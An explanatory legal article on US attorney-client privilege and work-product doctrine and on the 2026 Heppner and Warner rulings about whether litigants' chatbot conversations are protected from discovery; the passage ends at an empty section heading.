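# Generative AI and legal privilege: the Heppner and Warner rulings

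## Attorney-client privilege and work product in US law

On 10 February 2026, two US federal courts ruled on whether a litigant can keep the other side from seeing their exchanges with an AI chatbot. In New York, Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave no protection to a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In Michigan, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

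Both judges applied long-established protections. Attorney-client privilege protects against disclosure of confidential communications between client and lawyer that were made to get or give legal advice. Work product is material that someone prepares because of litigation, and the other side ordinarily cannot obtain it. A lawyer's letter to a client about a coming trial will usually count as both. But courts test for each separately, so a litigant can lose one protection and keep the other.

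In a US civil case, each side must normally hand over relevant information that the other requests, during a stage called discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the University of Iowa reprints in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, extends discovery to any "nonprivileged matter" that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A party that wants to withhold a relevant document must expressly claim a protection and describe the document well enough for the opponent to assess the claim. Lawyers call the list of these descriptions a privilege log. If the parties still disagree, the judge may read the documents in private, which is called in camera review.

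### The elements of privilege

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, whose decisions federal trial courts in New York must follow, stated the test for privilege in a drug case. Pooler (2011), in *United States v. Rodriguez*, wrote for the three-judge panel; lawyers cite the decision as *United States v. Mejia*, after a co-defendant. The privilege protects communications

1. between a client and the client's attorney,
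2. "that are intended to be, and in fact were, kept confidential",
3. whose purpose is to get or give legal advice.

Whoever claims the privilege must prove all three elements. Courts read the privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant information out of the case, but they recognize it so that clients will speak fully and frankly to their lawyers.

The case shows how strict the second element is. In March 2009, Joel Rodriguez telephoned his sister from a federal detention centre, knowing that the prison recorded his calls. He asked her to have their brother tell Rodriguez's lawyer that he wanted to plead guilty before an indictment. Prosecutors offered part of the recording at trial, and Rodriguez objected that the message was for his lawyer. The Second Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to admit it. Pooler compared the recording to an unsympathetic outsider listening in and concluded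 that Rodriguez could not show he had kept the message confidential. Nothing suggested that he was unable to call his lawyer directly on an unmonitored line.

The privilege sometimes covers communications with people other than the client and the lawyer. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit extended it to a client's communications with an accountant. The court reasoned that accounting is a foreign language to some lawyers and that the accountant's presence was necessary, or at least highly useful, to the consultation. Lawyers call this use of a non-lawyer as the lawyer's agent a Kovel arrangement. The exception is narrow, and as Pooler noted, a communication does not become privileged merely because it proves important to the lawyer's advice.

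### Work product, from Hickman to Rule 26(b)(3)

Work-product protection comes from a Supreme Court case about the sinking of a tugboat, the *J.M. Taylor*. It sank in the Delaware River at Philadelphia on 7 February 1943, and five of its nine crew drowned. Three days later the owners hired a law firm. One of its lawyers, Fortenbaugh, took signed statements from the four survivors and made notes of what some other witnesses told him. The representative of one of the dead sued and demanded exact copies of the written statements and a detailed account of the oral ones. When the owners and Fortenbaugh refused, the trial court held them in contempt and ordered them imprisoned until they complied.

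The Supreme Court took Fortenbaugh's side. Murphy (1947), in *Hickman v. Taylor*, accepted that attorney-client privilege does not cover what a lawyer learns from a witness. But the claimant had given no reason why he needed the material, and he could question the owners in writing and talk to the survivors himself. Murphy reasoned that lawyers need some privacy to sift facts, form theories and plan strategy. If opponents could get the results just by asking, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten."

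Murphy allowed that a party might obtain written witness statements by showing a good reason, for instance that the witnesses were no longer available. But he thought that in that case no showing of necessity could justify making Fortenbaugh produce his memories and notes of what people had told him.

Decades later, amendments to the federal civil and criminal rules codified work product (Blasie, 2018). Under the civil version, Rule 26(b)(3), one side ordinarily cannot discover documents prepared because of an actual or expected lawsuit "by or for another party or its representative". A representative can be an attorney, consultant, insurer or agent. For chatbots, the word "party" matters more than "representative", because on its face the rule covers what litigants write for their own case, whether or not a lawyer asked them to.

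An opponent may obtain protected material by showing that it has a "substantial need" for the material to prepare its case and cannot get a substantial equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. A signed statement from a witness who has since died might qualify. Even then, the court must protect opinion work product, which is anything that would reveal the "mental impressions, conclusions, opinions, or legal theories" of the other side's lawyer or another representative about the case. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, whose decisions federal trial courts in Michigan must follow, distinguishes more sharply between factual and opinion work product. According to *In re Columbia/HCA Healthcare Corporation Billing Practices Litigation* (Russell, 2002), an opponent who shows need may obtain factual work product, but cannot obtain opinion work product unless the holder has given up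 the protection.

The clause on opinions names the attorney and other representatives but not the party, so it does not settle how much extra protection litigants without a lawyer get for their own theories.

Rule 26 governs civil cases, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Nobles* (1975) that the work product doctrine also applies in criminal cases, and called its role there "even more vital". The Court said the doctrine at its core shelters the attorney's mental processes. In *United States v. Stewart* (2003), Judge Cedarbaum, a trial judge in New York, observed that courts borrow freely from civil cases in criminal cases, although it is not obvious that the doctrine has developed in the same way in both. The difference hardly matters when a lawyer writes the document, because the civil rule's text and *Hickman*'s reasoning then lead to the same result, but they can lead to opposite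 results when a client writes it alone.

### Two tests for waiver

Waiver is the loss of a protection through the holder's own conduct, usually by disclosing the material. Voluntary disclosure to almost any outsider waives attorney-client privilege. Courts recognise a few exceptions, including disclosure to experts who help the lawyer advise and information shared between co-defendants. Work-product protection is harder to waive. A party waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (Dunning, Kolodner, Last and colleagues, 2026) describes the Sixth Circuit's version of this test as consistent with the law in other jurisdictions.

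The tests differ because the protections have different purposes. Privilege exists to encourage candour between client and lawyer, and a client who tells an outsider the same thing seems not to have needed the secrecy. Work product protection keeps one side's preparation from its opponent, "not necessarily from the rest of the world generally", a phrase Cedarbaum quoted from an earlier appeals court decision. On that view, disclosure waives the protection if it substantially increases an adversary's chances of getting the document.

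A government agency can count as an adversary, so giving it documents can waive protection even if it promises to keep them confidential. Columbia/HCA, a hospital company under investigation for Medicare fraud, gave the Department of Justice internal audits of its billing. The Department agreed that the disclosure would not waive privilege or work-product protection. The company settled for $840 million. Private insurers and individuals then sued over their own bills and asked for the same audits. Judge Russell and one other judge held that the company had lost both protections against everyone. Judge Boggs dissented, arguing that companies would stop volunteering documents to investigators and that less information would come out overall.

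An example without AI shows how the tests apply to a single document. A client is suing a builder over a collapsed roof. She writes a timeline of the building work for use at trial, emails it to her lawyer for advice, and later shows it to a friend.

The email is privileged at first because the client sent it to her lawyer, in confidence, for legal advice. She waives the privilege by showing the timeline to her friend, who has no part in that advice. If she had never sent it to the lawyer, there would have been no privileged communication. The timeline is still protected as work product under Rule 26(b)(3), because she is a party and wrote it for trial. Showing it to the friend doesn't waive that protection, since the friend is not an adversary and has no reason to pass it on. She would probably lose it if the friend worked for the builder.

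The builder can still argue substantial need, but he will probably fail because he can question her under oath about each date and has his own records of the job. If she has marked the dates that she thinks will defeat his defence, those notes will be harder for him to get than the dates. Work product protects the document but not the facts in it, so she cannot refuse to say when the roof fell just because she wrote the date there.

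In a similar case, the businesswoman Martha Stewart emailed one of her lawyers in June 2002 with an account of a share sale that the government was investigating, and forwarded the email to her daughter the next day. Judge Cedarbaum held that the forwarding waived privilege and that the family tie made no difference. The email remained protected as work product, because sending it to a daughter who would keep it to herself did not substantially raise the risk of prosecutors obtaining it. It was protected even though it contained only facts, revealed nothing of the lawyers' thinking, and does not appear to have been specifically requested by them. However, the lawyers had been asking Stewart for facts for months, so the case is less helpful to a client who writes without any prompting from a lawyer.

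Labeling a document work product does not protect it. *Not so privileged* (Brooksbank and Kelly, 2025) describes *Allen v. Christensen*, in which a plaintiff withheld ten emails as work product. The Massachusetts Superior Court read them in camera and protected one, a chronology the plaintiff had prepared specifically for the litigation. The other nine were factual messages or forwarded documents, and sending an existing document to a lawyer does not make it work product. The plaintiff had also waived any privilege by forwarding the emails to relatives.

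### How chatbot records reach a case

If the client with the collapsed roof types her timeline into a chatbot as a prompt, the company that provides the chatbot receives a copy. It also handles the chatbot's replies (outputs) and any files she uploads. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists inputs and outputs among the data the company processes to provide its services. OpenAI's US policy of September 2026 lets the company train its models on prompts, files, images, audio and video unless the user opts out, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *OpenAI privacy policy*.

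How long Anthropic stores users' data depends on their settings. Its *Updates to our consumer terms* keeps a 30-day retention period for users who do not let the company train on their data. It also announces a five-year period, which applies to feedback about Claude's answers, among other things.

These terms apply to consumer tools, which are AI services open to the public under the provider's standard conditions. A business can instead buy an enterprise tool under a contract that restricts how the provider may use the customer's data and with whom it may share that data.

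Chatbot records can come into a case by three routes:

- **Seizure.** Investigators with a search warrant take the user's papers and devices. FBI agents obtained Heppner's exchanges with Claude in this way.
- **A request to the party.** In civil discovery the opponent asks the user for the records. Gilbarco asked Warner for all documents and information about her use of third-party AI tools in the lawsuit.
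- **A subpoena to the provider.** A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence, and it can reach a company that is not a party to the case.

Government agencies and private litigants are in different positions when they request user data from an AI provider. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI discloses user data to government agencies on valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI does not intend the policy for requests from its users or other civil or criminal litigants. A private opponent will probably find it simpler to ask the user, who is already before the court and may well have copies.

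### The weight of a trial judge's ruling

Rakoff and Patti both sit in federal district courts, the trial courts of the federal system. Rakoff is a district judge and has full authority over his cases. Patti is a magistrate judge, a rank below district judge, and decides matters that district judges refer to him, very often discovery disputes. District Judge Gershwin Drain had referred the motions in *Warner* to Patti, and the parties had fourteen days after receiving Patti's order to file objections with Drain.

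Neither ruling binds other courts. A federal trial judge must follow the Supreme Court and the court of appeals for the local circuit, but may only find other trial judges' decisions persuasive, even those from the same district. Rakoff relied on this rule in *Heppner* when the defence cited *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 ruling by a magistrate judge of the same New York district court. He answered that it was "not binding" and that he disagreed with it.

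Each judge had an appeals court decision to follow but had to work out how it applied to a chatbot. Rakoff applied *Mejia*, which concerned a recorded telephone call, to the privilege question, and Patti applied *Columbia/HCA*, which concerned hospital audits, to the waiver question.

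## United States v. Heppner: attorney-client privilege

Bradley Heppner founded and ran the financial services company Beneficient and chaired the board of GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company. On 28 October 2025, a grand jury in New York indicted him for securities fraud, wire fraud and related offences. Prosecutors allege that he cheated GWG's investors out of more than $150 million by lying about two private companies he controlled and having GWG make deals that served his own interests. They also allege that he spent $40 million of the money renovating his Dallas mansion, according to the trade news site PPC Land. He pleaded not guilty.

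Earlier in 2025, before he was charged, Heppner had received a grand jury subpoena and learned from discussions with the government that he was the target of its investigation. He already had lawyers from Quinn Emanuel. Without any suggestion from them, he used Claude to prepare reports outlining a defence strategy and possible factual and legal arguments. About 31 documents record his exchanges with Claude, and he later shared their contents with his lawyers.

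Much of what the court knew about Heppner's use of AI came from a telephone call between a prosecutor and Quinn Emanuel on 2 February 2026. Berman (2026) reproduces the prosecutor's notes of the call in *A.I. Privilege, Heppner, and How Did the Court Learn About the Absence*. The firm said Heppner typed in the government's allegations and things his lawyers had told him, and made every report to discuss with them. It also said it had not directed him to run the searches. Rakoff repeatedly returned to that concession. Berman does not blame the firm for making it, since date stamps or other evidence might have shown the same thing.

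The government already had Heppner's documents when it asked the court to rule on them. FBI agents took them from his home under a search warrant on 4 November 2025. His lawyers then claimed privilege and listed them in a privilege log, and in December the two sides agreed that the government would set them aside unread until the judge decided. On 6 February 2026 the government asked for a ruling that neither privilege nor work product protected them. Rakoff's ruling allowed prosecutors to read them. Some law firms wrongly described the outcome as an order to hand the documents over. Nixon Peabody (2026) wrote that the government "moved to compel production", and Fitch Even's *SDNY Rejects Privilege and Work Product* described a ruling that compelled it. Steptoe, another law firm, wrote that the documents "must be disclosed", but correctly added that the government had obtained them under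 the warrant.

A claim of privilege doesn't stop investigators from seizing documents under a valid warrant, though it can limit what they may read afterwards. Roth and Wexler note in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that the same New York court applied this rule again in June 2026, when it refused in *United States v. Kim* to let a privilege claim block a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT exchanges. The government had sought the prompts from OpenAI.

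Rakoff knew of no earlier decision on whether a user's exchanges with a public AI platform could be privileged. He applied the three-part test from *Mejia* and found that Heppner's documents lacked at least two of the elements and perhaps all three.

### Claude is not a lawyer

The first element is a communication between a client and the client's attorney. Heppner did not argue that Claude was an attorney, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the claim. He quoted a 2025 order from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, also in his district, for the rule that attorney-client privilege does not cover a discussion of legal issues between two non-attorneys.

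Some commentators had already argued that this was the wrong question, because typing into Claude is more like using a cloud-based word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff answered that using a word processor is not privileged in itself either. He added that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", in this context one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and is subject to discipline.

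The second answer comes from *Against an AI Privilege*, a November 2025 essay in which the law professor Ira Robbins opposes a new privilege for conversations with AI, comparable to the ones for psychotherapists and clergy. The existing privileges, he argues, share four features: a trusting human relationship, a recipient with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a protected purpose, and a public benefit large enough to justify losing the evidence. He finds all four missing when someone confides in a chatbot. Providers can change their privacy terms, and no court or licensing board can discipline software as it can a professional. He points out that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators, even though they can compute like accountants. He also fears that litigants would pass damaging material through a chatbot to hide it. For conversations about mental health, he would have legislatures restrict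 what chatbot providers may keep and disclose.

These are good reasons not to invent a new privilege, but Heppner hadn't asked for one. He claimed the existing privilege, arguing that he was preparing to talk to his lawyers, and his relationship with them had every feature on Robbins's list. Rakoff had to decide whether Claude's part in the preparation took it outside that relationship. Robbins is less helpful on that question because he writes mainly about people who consult a chatbot without a lawyer, and accepts that the ordinary rules cover AI that assists counsel.

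Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper developed the word-processor argument in the *Sedona Conference Journal* in April 2026. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, heads the American Arbitration Association. Klapper founded an AI company serving courts and once worked at Quinn Emanuel. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) summarises their article and replies to it. McCormack and Klapper object that Rakoff treated Claude as an interlocutor, a participant in a conversation, when it is a computational tool. They think a court should first ask whether the information was privileged, and then whether putting it into the tool waived the privilege. They argue that telling an outsider something matters because the outsider might testify about it, have to produce it, or choose to pass it on, and that Claude poses none of these risks.

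Langan is a federal judge's career law clerk, and Herrera and Nugent were summer interns in the same chambers. Writing in their own names for a federal court bar association in New York, they defend Rakoff by applying McCormack and Klapper's own test. They point out that a chatbot composes new replies, much as a person does in conversation, whereas older software mostly stores, sends or calculates. Some chatbots also remember earlier sessions and might be compelled to produce those memories. They argue that it is circular to say a machine cannot testify because it is not human.

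The point about new replies is stronger than the point about storage. Email providers also store years of messages that a court can order them to produce, yet clients can still email their lawyers without losing the privilege. So storing information doesn't by itself make a chatbot an interlocutor.

Elizabeth Guo made a simpler version of the tool argument on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog in March 2026. As Roth and Wexler describe it, Guo compares a client's confidential use of AI before meeting a lawyer to writing on a notepad. She cites cases in which courts protected notes that clients had written for their lawyers in Google Docs or Google Slides, and observes that the courts did not seem to care that the software was not an attorney.

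Roth and Wexler think that Rakoff got privilege wrong, but they don't accept this comparison to Google Docs. People use Google Docs to record their own thoughts, but they also use chatbots to learn things they don't know, as they might consult a human expert. For a conversation with a human expert to be privileged, the client has to show that the expert's help was necessary for getting legal advice. If chatbots were treated like Google Docs, a client could keep even pointless legal questions secret without showing any need for them. Roth and Wexler suggest that chatbots may belong somewhere between Google Docs and a human expert.

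Quinn Emanuel, the firm that represented Heppner, also argues for treating AI as a tool. Its *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026), published three months after the ruling, does not attack the decision. The firm argues that protection follows the lawyer or litigant who uses the tool, and that Heppner lost because no lawyer was involved when he used Claude.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with Rakoff on this first ground. They argue that if Heppner had searched Google for "securities fraud defense strategies" and later given his lawyer the results, the results would not have been privileged, and neither would a conversation with a knowledgeable friend who wasn't a lawyer. The prosecutors had made a similar comparison to Google searches and library books. Curl and Kshirsagar think the first ground was enough to decide the privilege claim and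 that Rakoff should have stopped there.

### Confidentiality and Anthropic's privacy policy

Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential. He relied mainly on the privacy policy that Claude's users accept, and cited the version of 19 February 2025. The archived text supports only part of his account of the policy.

| Subject | Rakoff's account | Anthropic's policy of 19 February 2025 |
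|---|---|---|
| Collection | The company collects users' inputs and Claude's outputs | The same |
| Training | The company uses this data to train Claude | The company will not train its models on inputs or outputs unless the conversation is flagged for safety review, the user reports it (for instance as feedback), or the user opts in |
| Authorities | The company may disclose the data to "governmental regulatory authorities" | The company may do so "as required by law", including in response to requests or to assist investigations |
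| Disputes | The company may disclose personal data in connection with claims, disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena | The same, and the policy does not mention a subpoena |

Rakoff's serious mistake was to write as if Anthropic trained Claude on everyone's conversations, when under the policy he cited, it did not do so by default. The misreading may come from an earlier passage in the policy, which lists data provided by users among the sources for training. The restriction appears only later.

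Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 28 August, let users of its consumer plans choose whether the company could train on their chats. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and the new terms applied only to chats they started or resumed after accepting them. Rakoff did not say in which months Heppner had used Claude or what settings he had chosen, so some of the chats may fall under the new terms, which Rakoff did not cite.

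Rakoff's second authority on confidentiality was another order from the OpenAI copyright litigation, dated 5 January 2026 and concerning users' chat logs. The court found that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to the platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business. The court was weighing users' privacy to decide what OpenAI must produce. It was not ruling on a user's claim of privilege or asking whether a client had tried to keep something confidential for a lawyer, so the order supports Rakoff by analogy at most.

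Curl and Kshirsagar mainly object that the same reasoning would remove confidentiality from ordinary online services. They write that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's, and that lawyers and clients keep privileged documents there every day. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 477R lets lawyers send client information electronically if they take reasonable steps to protect it, and its Formal Opinion 512 extends this approach to lawyers' use of generative AI. Both opinions are ethical guidance for lawyers, so they don't determine when a client's own use of software is confidential for purposes of privilege.

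Curl and Kshirsagar also cite two court decisions. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee who opened personal email on a work computer kept her privilege, despite the employer's policy on monitoring internet traffic. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that Google's terms of service "did not extinguish" a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. The second decision is a problem for Rakoff's ruling, which does not mention it. It concerned privacy rather than privilege, but so did the OpenAI order he relied on, and unlike that order, the Second Circuit's decisions bind him.

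Langan and colleagues concede that Anthropic's terms on access and disclosure resemble those of cloud services whose use has not destroyed confidentiality, but they see training on users' inputs as the difference. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce parts of their training text. In a January 2026 study, Ahmed and colleagues extracted long passages of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from three other companies. If a user typed in something distinctive, a later model might in theory repeat it to a stranger. Langan and colleagues accept that the risk may be small enough to be reasonable, but they don't think it is zero.

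In this defence, Langan and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy of January 2026 to show that the company trains on chats unless users opt out, but that policy took effect two months after the FBI seized Heppner's documents. Under the policy that Rakoff cited, Anthropic trained on chats only in the three exceptional situations. Without general training, their argument rests only on the fact that Anthropic stored the chats and could disclose them, and they have already conceded that cloud services do much the same.

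Even regular training might not be decisive. Roth and Wexler argue that the legal test is whether a client took reasonable steps to keep a communication confidential, not whether it stayed perfectly secret. A client who confides in an impostor keeps the privilege if the client reasonably believed the person was an attorney. Clients are also not required to study the technical fine print of an online service. Roth and Wexler think a model that trains on a client's prompts is unlikely to reveal incriminating details linked to that client by name.

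Rakoff's comparison with *Mejia* is harder to answer. The prisoner in that case knew the prison was recording his calls, and he had a more private way to reach his lawyer. Heppner could also have called or written to his lawyers directly. But he was not using Claude to relay a message to them, and a long privacy policy that a user has accepted is a much less obvious warning than knowing that calls are being recorded.

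The defence could also compare Heppner's documents to confidential notes that a client prepares intending to share them with an attorney. Rakoff cited *United States v. DeFonte*, a 2006 Second Circuit decision, as the authority on such notes, but held that Heppner's documents were different because Heppner had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude".

How convincing this is depends on whether Claude is a third party or a tool. Heppner showed his notes to an outsider before his lawyers saw them if Claude is a third party, but only wrote them on a computer if Claude is a kind of word processor. Curl and Kshirsagar observe that Rakoff was inconsistent about this. He treated Claude as software when explaining why it could not have a professional relationship with Heppner, but as someone to whom Heppner had disclosed secrets when discussing confidentiality.

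It's also unclear how far the privilege protects private notes. Curl and Kshirsagar think the same material would probably not have been privileged if Heppner had written it on a legal pad and the FBI had taken it from his desk before he gave it to his lawyer. Rakoff's use of *DeFonte* suggests that such notes could be privileged if the client wrote them for the lawyer and kept them private. Robbins remarks that nobody treats a diary as privileged merely because it is sensitive, but a diary is usually not meant for a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers insisted that all his reports were.

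### The purpose of the exchanges

The third element requires that the communication be made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff thought Heppner did not meet it either, but wrote that the issue "perhaps presents a closer call". Quinn Emanuel's article leaves out this doubt and says the court found all three elements lacking.

The statement that Heppner had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel" made this a closer question. Rakoff didn't reject the statement as untrue, but reasoned that because Heppner had acted of his own accord, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, not whether he later gave the results to his lawyers. Claude disclaims giving legal advice. When the prosecutors asked whether it could, it replied that it was not a lawyer and could not provide formal legal advice, and it recommended consulting a qualified attorney.

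The disclaimer is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, because someone can want legal advice from a source that warns against relying on it. Claude gave the disclaimer in answer to a direct question from prosecutors, while the reports it had produced for Heppner outlined a strategy for his defence.

The reasoning also prevents a client who uses a chatbot on his own initiative from establishing privilege. If Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, his claim fails on the first ground because Claude is not a lawyer, and if he wanted it from his lawyers, his claim fails on the third because he was not seeking it from Claude. On this view, the purpose of the exchanges could help him only if his lawyers had told him to use the chatbot.

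One practical reason for being strict is that a client can always say afterwards that a document was meant for a lawyer, and a judge can rarely check. Robbins thinks that sorting people's purposes after the fact would be unworkable given how many conversations people have with chatbots. But courts already examine purpose when clients email their lawyers about a mixture of business and law, and the person claiming the privilege has the burden of proof. Rakoff could have asked for evidence that Heppner wrote the reports for particular meetings with his lawyers, but he treated the lack of direction from the lawyers as decisive.

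### Kovel and counsel-directed use

Rakoff suggested that the analysis could have changed if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a highly trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. He cited two Second Circuit decisions, *Kovel* and *United States v. Adlman* (1995).

In *Kovel*, Judge Friendly reasoned that a client who speaks only a foreign language should not lose the privilege by using an interpreter to consult a lawyer. He put the client's accountant in the same position as the interpreter. *Adlman* shows how a Kovel arrangement can fail. A company asked an accounting firm to analyse the tax consequences of a planned reorganisation, and later claimed that the firm had been helping its lawyer. The Second Circuit refused the privilege because the company had not proved that the accountants were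 working for the lawyer on that occasion rather than giving the company their usual advice.

In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), the same court refused to protect a lawyer's conversations with an investment banker about a proposed transaction. The banker's information helped the lawyer advise the client, but the banker's role was not to help the lawyer understand what the client said.

Rakoff's remark about direction is dictum, a comment on facts the judge did not have to decide on, because Heppner's lawyers had conceded that they gave no direction. It is not part of the holding, the ruling that later courts may have to follow. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) also calls it dictum, and Cleary Gottlieb writes that Rakoff "suggested" the possibility. Rakoff himself hedged with "might" and "arguably". Washington Legal Foundation (2026)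 lists counsel-directed use among the questions he left open, along with non-public AI tools, providers with different privacy policies and lawyers' own use of AI.

The remark does not fit easily with the rest of the opinion. If Claude could act as a lawyer's agent, it could be part of a privileged consultation without having a trusting human relationship. Robbins would not treat Claude as a lawyer's agent, since an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and owes them duties. A lawyer's instruction would not change Anthropic's privacy policy, so a client who used the same consumer tool under the same terms at a lawyer's request would still have to overcome Rakoff's second ground.

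Roth and Wexler argue that Rakoff misunderstood *Kovel* by making so much depend on the lawyer. As they read the cases, the test is whether the helper was necessary for getting legal services, regardless of who chose the helper. Friendly himself saw "no significant difference" between an interpreter the lawyer sends the client to and one the client brings along. In *Farahmand v. Jamshidi* (2005), a federal court in Washington, DC, protected notes a client had written in Farsi to help him talk to his attorney, even though the client's son-in-law was present as an interpreter when the client and attorney discussed them.

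On this reading, a client could try to show that a chatbot was necessary to organise facts before a meeting or to put an idea into words a lawyer would understand. Roth and Wexler are especially concerned with defendants whose public defenders have too many cases to do enough research, but would not protect every request for a second opinion.

Their argument about who chooses the helper is strong, because it rests on *Kovel*'s own words, and Rakoff did not address it. It is less clear that most chatbot use would count as necessary. Courts disagree about how much need a client must show. Under *Kovel*, help qualifies if it is "necessary, or at least highly useful", but the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit requires it to be nearly indispensable, not just convenient. In the classic cases, the interpreter or accountant had a skill that the lawyer lacked, whereas an overworked public defender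 lacks time. Roth and Wexler answer that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting too, so the classic cases can also be seen as being about limited resources.

Heppner would have had trouble with this test. He was represented by a large law firm, and his lawyers described the reports as a way to consolidate his thoughts, which sounds useful but not essential. Roth and Wexler admit that he might still have lost, but they object that he never had a proper chance to offer evidence of need because the court applied the wrong rule.

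Curl and Kshirsagar put the cost of a legal interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour and of a forensic accountant at $300 to $500. Clients who can afford these experts may keep the privilege when they use them to communicate with a lawyer, while those who rely on a cheap AI translator could lose it under Rakoff's confidentiality ground. A translation tool fits *Kovel* much better than Heppner's strategy reports do, because it does exactly what Friendly's interpreter did.

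### Later sharing and information from counsel

Heppner's lawyers also based their privilege claim on the fact that he had given them the material. Rakoff answered that non-privileged communications are not "alchemically changed into privileged ones" when a client shares them with counsel, even if Heppner had intended to share them from the start. He relied on *Gould v. Mitsui* (1987), a Second Circuit decision, for the rule that documents that would not be privileged in the client's hands do not become privileged when the client gives them to a lawyer.

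Critics of the ruling have largely not challenged the rule that sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged, and it would be hard to attack. Without the rule, a company could protect any embarrassing memo by sending a copy to its lawyers. The rule does not expose what Heppner said to his lawyers when he gave them the reports. For example, a confidential question about whether one of Claude's arguments would work could still be privileged. But the rule applies only if Heppner's exchanges with Claude were unprotected when he made them, so it adds nothing to Rakoff's three grounds for finding that they were.

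At the hearing, Heppner's counsel suggested in passing that the documents might be privileged because they incorporated things his lawyers had told him. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if some of that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by typing it into Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider.

This footnote has caused some confusion about what the case decided. Rakoff's main conclusion was that the exchanges with Claude had never been privileged, and a person can only waive a privilege that exists. Langan and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole ruling as one about waiver. Roth and Wexler explain the difference between waiving a privilege and never having one with the example of a client who tells his attorney that he robbed a bank and writes the same thing in his diary the following night. What he told the attorney remains privileged,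 but the government may read the diary entry if it finds the diary during a search, because the entry was never privileged.

Roth and Wexler go too far, though, in saying that Rakoff did not rule that Heppner had waived privilege over what his lawyers told him. He did rule that in the footnote, at least for whatever Heppner typed in. The footnote is also the best support for the view that using AI automatically waives privilege, a view that Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects as an overstatement. Rakoff tied the waiver to a consumer tool and to Anthropic's privacy policy, under which he thought Heppner could not reasonably expect his inputs to stay private. A tool with stricter privacy terms would at least require a new analysis.

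The footnote matters most to clients who paste a lawyer's privileged email into a chatbot to have it explained. On Rakoff's reasoning, the client would lose the privilege for the pasted text. He did not say whether prosecutors could then demand the original email or the lawyer's other advice on the same subject. The government had asked only about the documents from the search.

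## United States v. Heppner: work product and the later trial

Rakoff also rejected the claim by Heppner's lawyers that the Claude documents were work product. This had looked like the easier claim, because work product doesn't have to pass between a client and a lawyer, and Heppner had written the documents while expecting an indictment. Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had prepared them in anticipation of litigation, but he denied protection because Heppner's lawyers had neither written nor requested them, and because they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

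### Who made the documents

The facts behind both findings came from the defence. At the hearing on 10 February 2026, Benjamin O'Neil of Quinn Emanuel conceded that Heppner had prepared the documents "of his own volition", as Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026) reported. According to Bloomberg Government's *Client's AI Chats Aren't Privileged. What's the Rule for Counsel?*, O'Neil had not known that Heppner was creating them. Rakoff concluded from this that Heppner was not acting as his lawyers' agent when he used Claude.

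Counsel also conceded that the documents did "affect" the defence strategy later but did not "reflect" it when Heppner created them. A client's report affects a lawyer's strategy if it gives the lawyer a new idea, whereas a report that reflects the strategy repeats an idea the lawyer already had, so an opponent who reads it learns what the lawyer was thinking. Rakoff treated only reports that reflect strategy as a threat to the lawyer's privacy.

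The concession is hard to reconcile with O'Neil's argument at the hearing that the documents incorporated information Quinn Emanuel had given Heppner. If some of that information was advice about how to defend the case, prosecutors could learn the firm's thinking from the documents. Rakoff discussed this information only in his footnote on attorney-client privilege. He did not mention reading the documents in camera, so his finding on strategy seems to rest on counsel's answer rather than the documents' contents. A defence lawyer who did not make the same concession could ask the judge to look for passages that repeat legal advice and protect at least those.

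The work-product half of the opinion does not depend on Heppner's use of Claude. Rakoff did not return to Anthropic's privacy policy or ask whether Heppner had disclosed the material to an adversary, which is the test for waiving work product. He mentioned waiver only in the footnote on privilege. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* (2026) therefore reads the holding as covering anything a client creates without counsel's direction, whether by hand or with AI. Langan and colleagues' waiver reading fails here too, because Rakoff held that Heppner had no work-product protection to waive.

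For a client trying to avoid Heppner's result, an enterprise tool with strict confidentiality terms might help show that an exchange was confidential, as privilege requires. Under Rakoff's reasoning, those terms would not help the client's work product claim, but a request from the lawyer might be enough to support it.

### The Second Circuit cases

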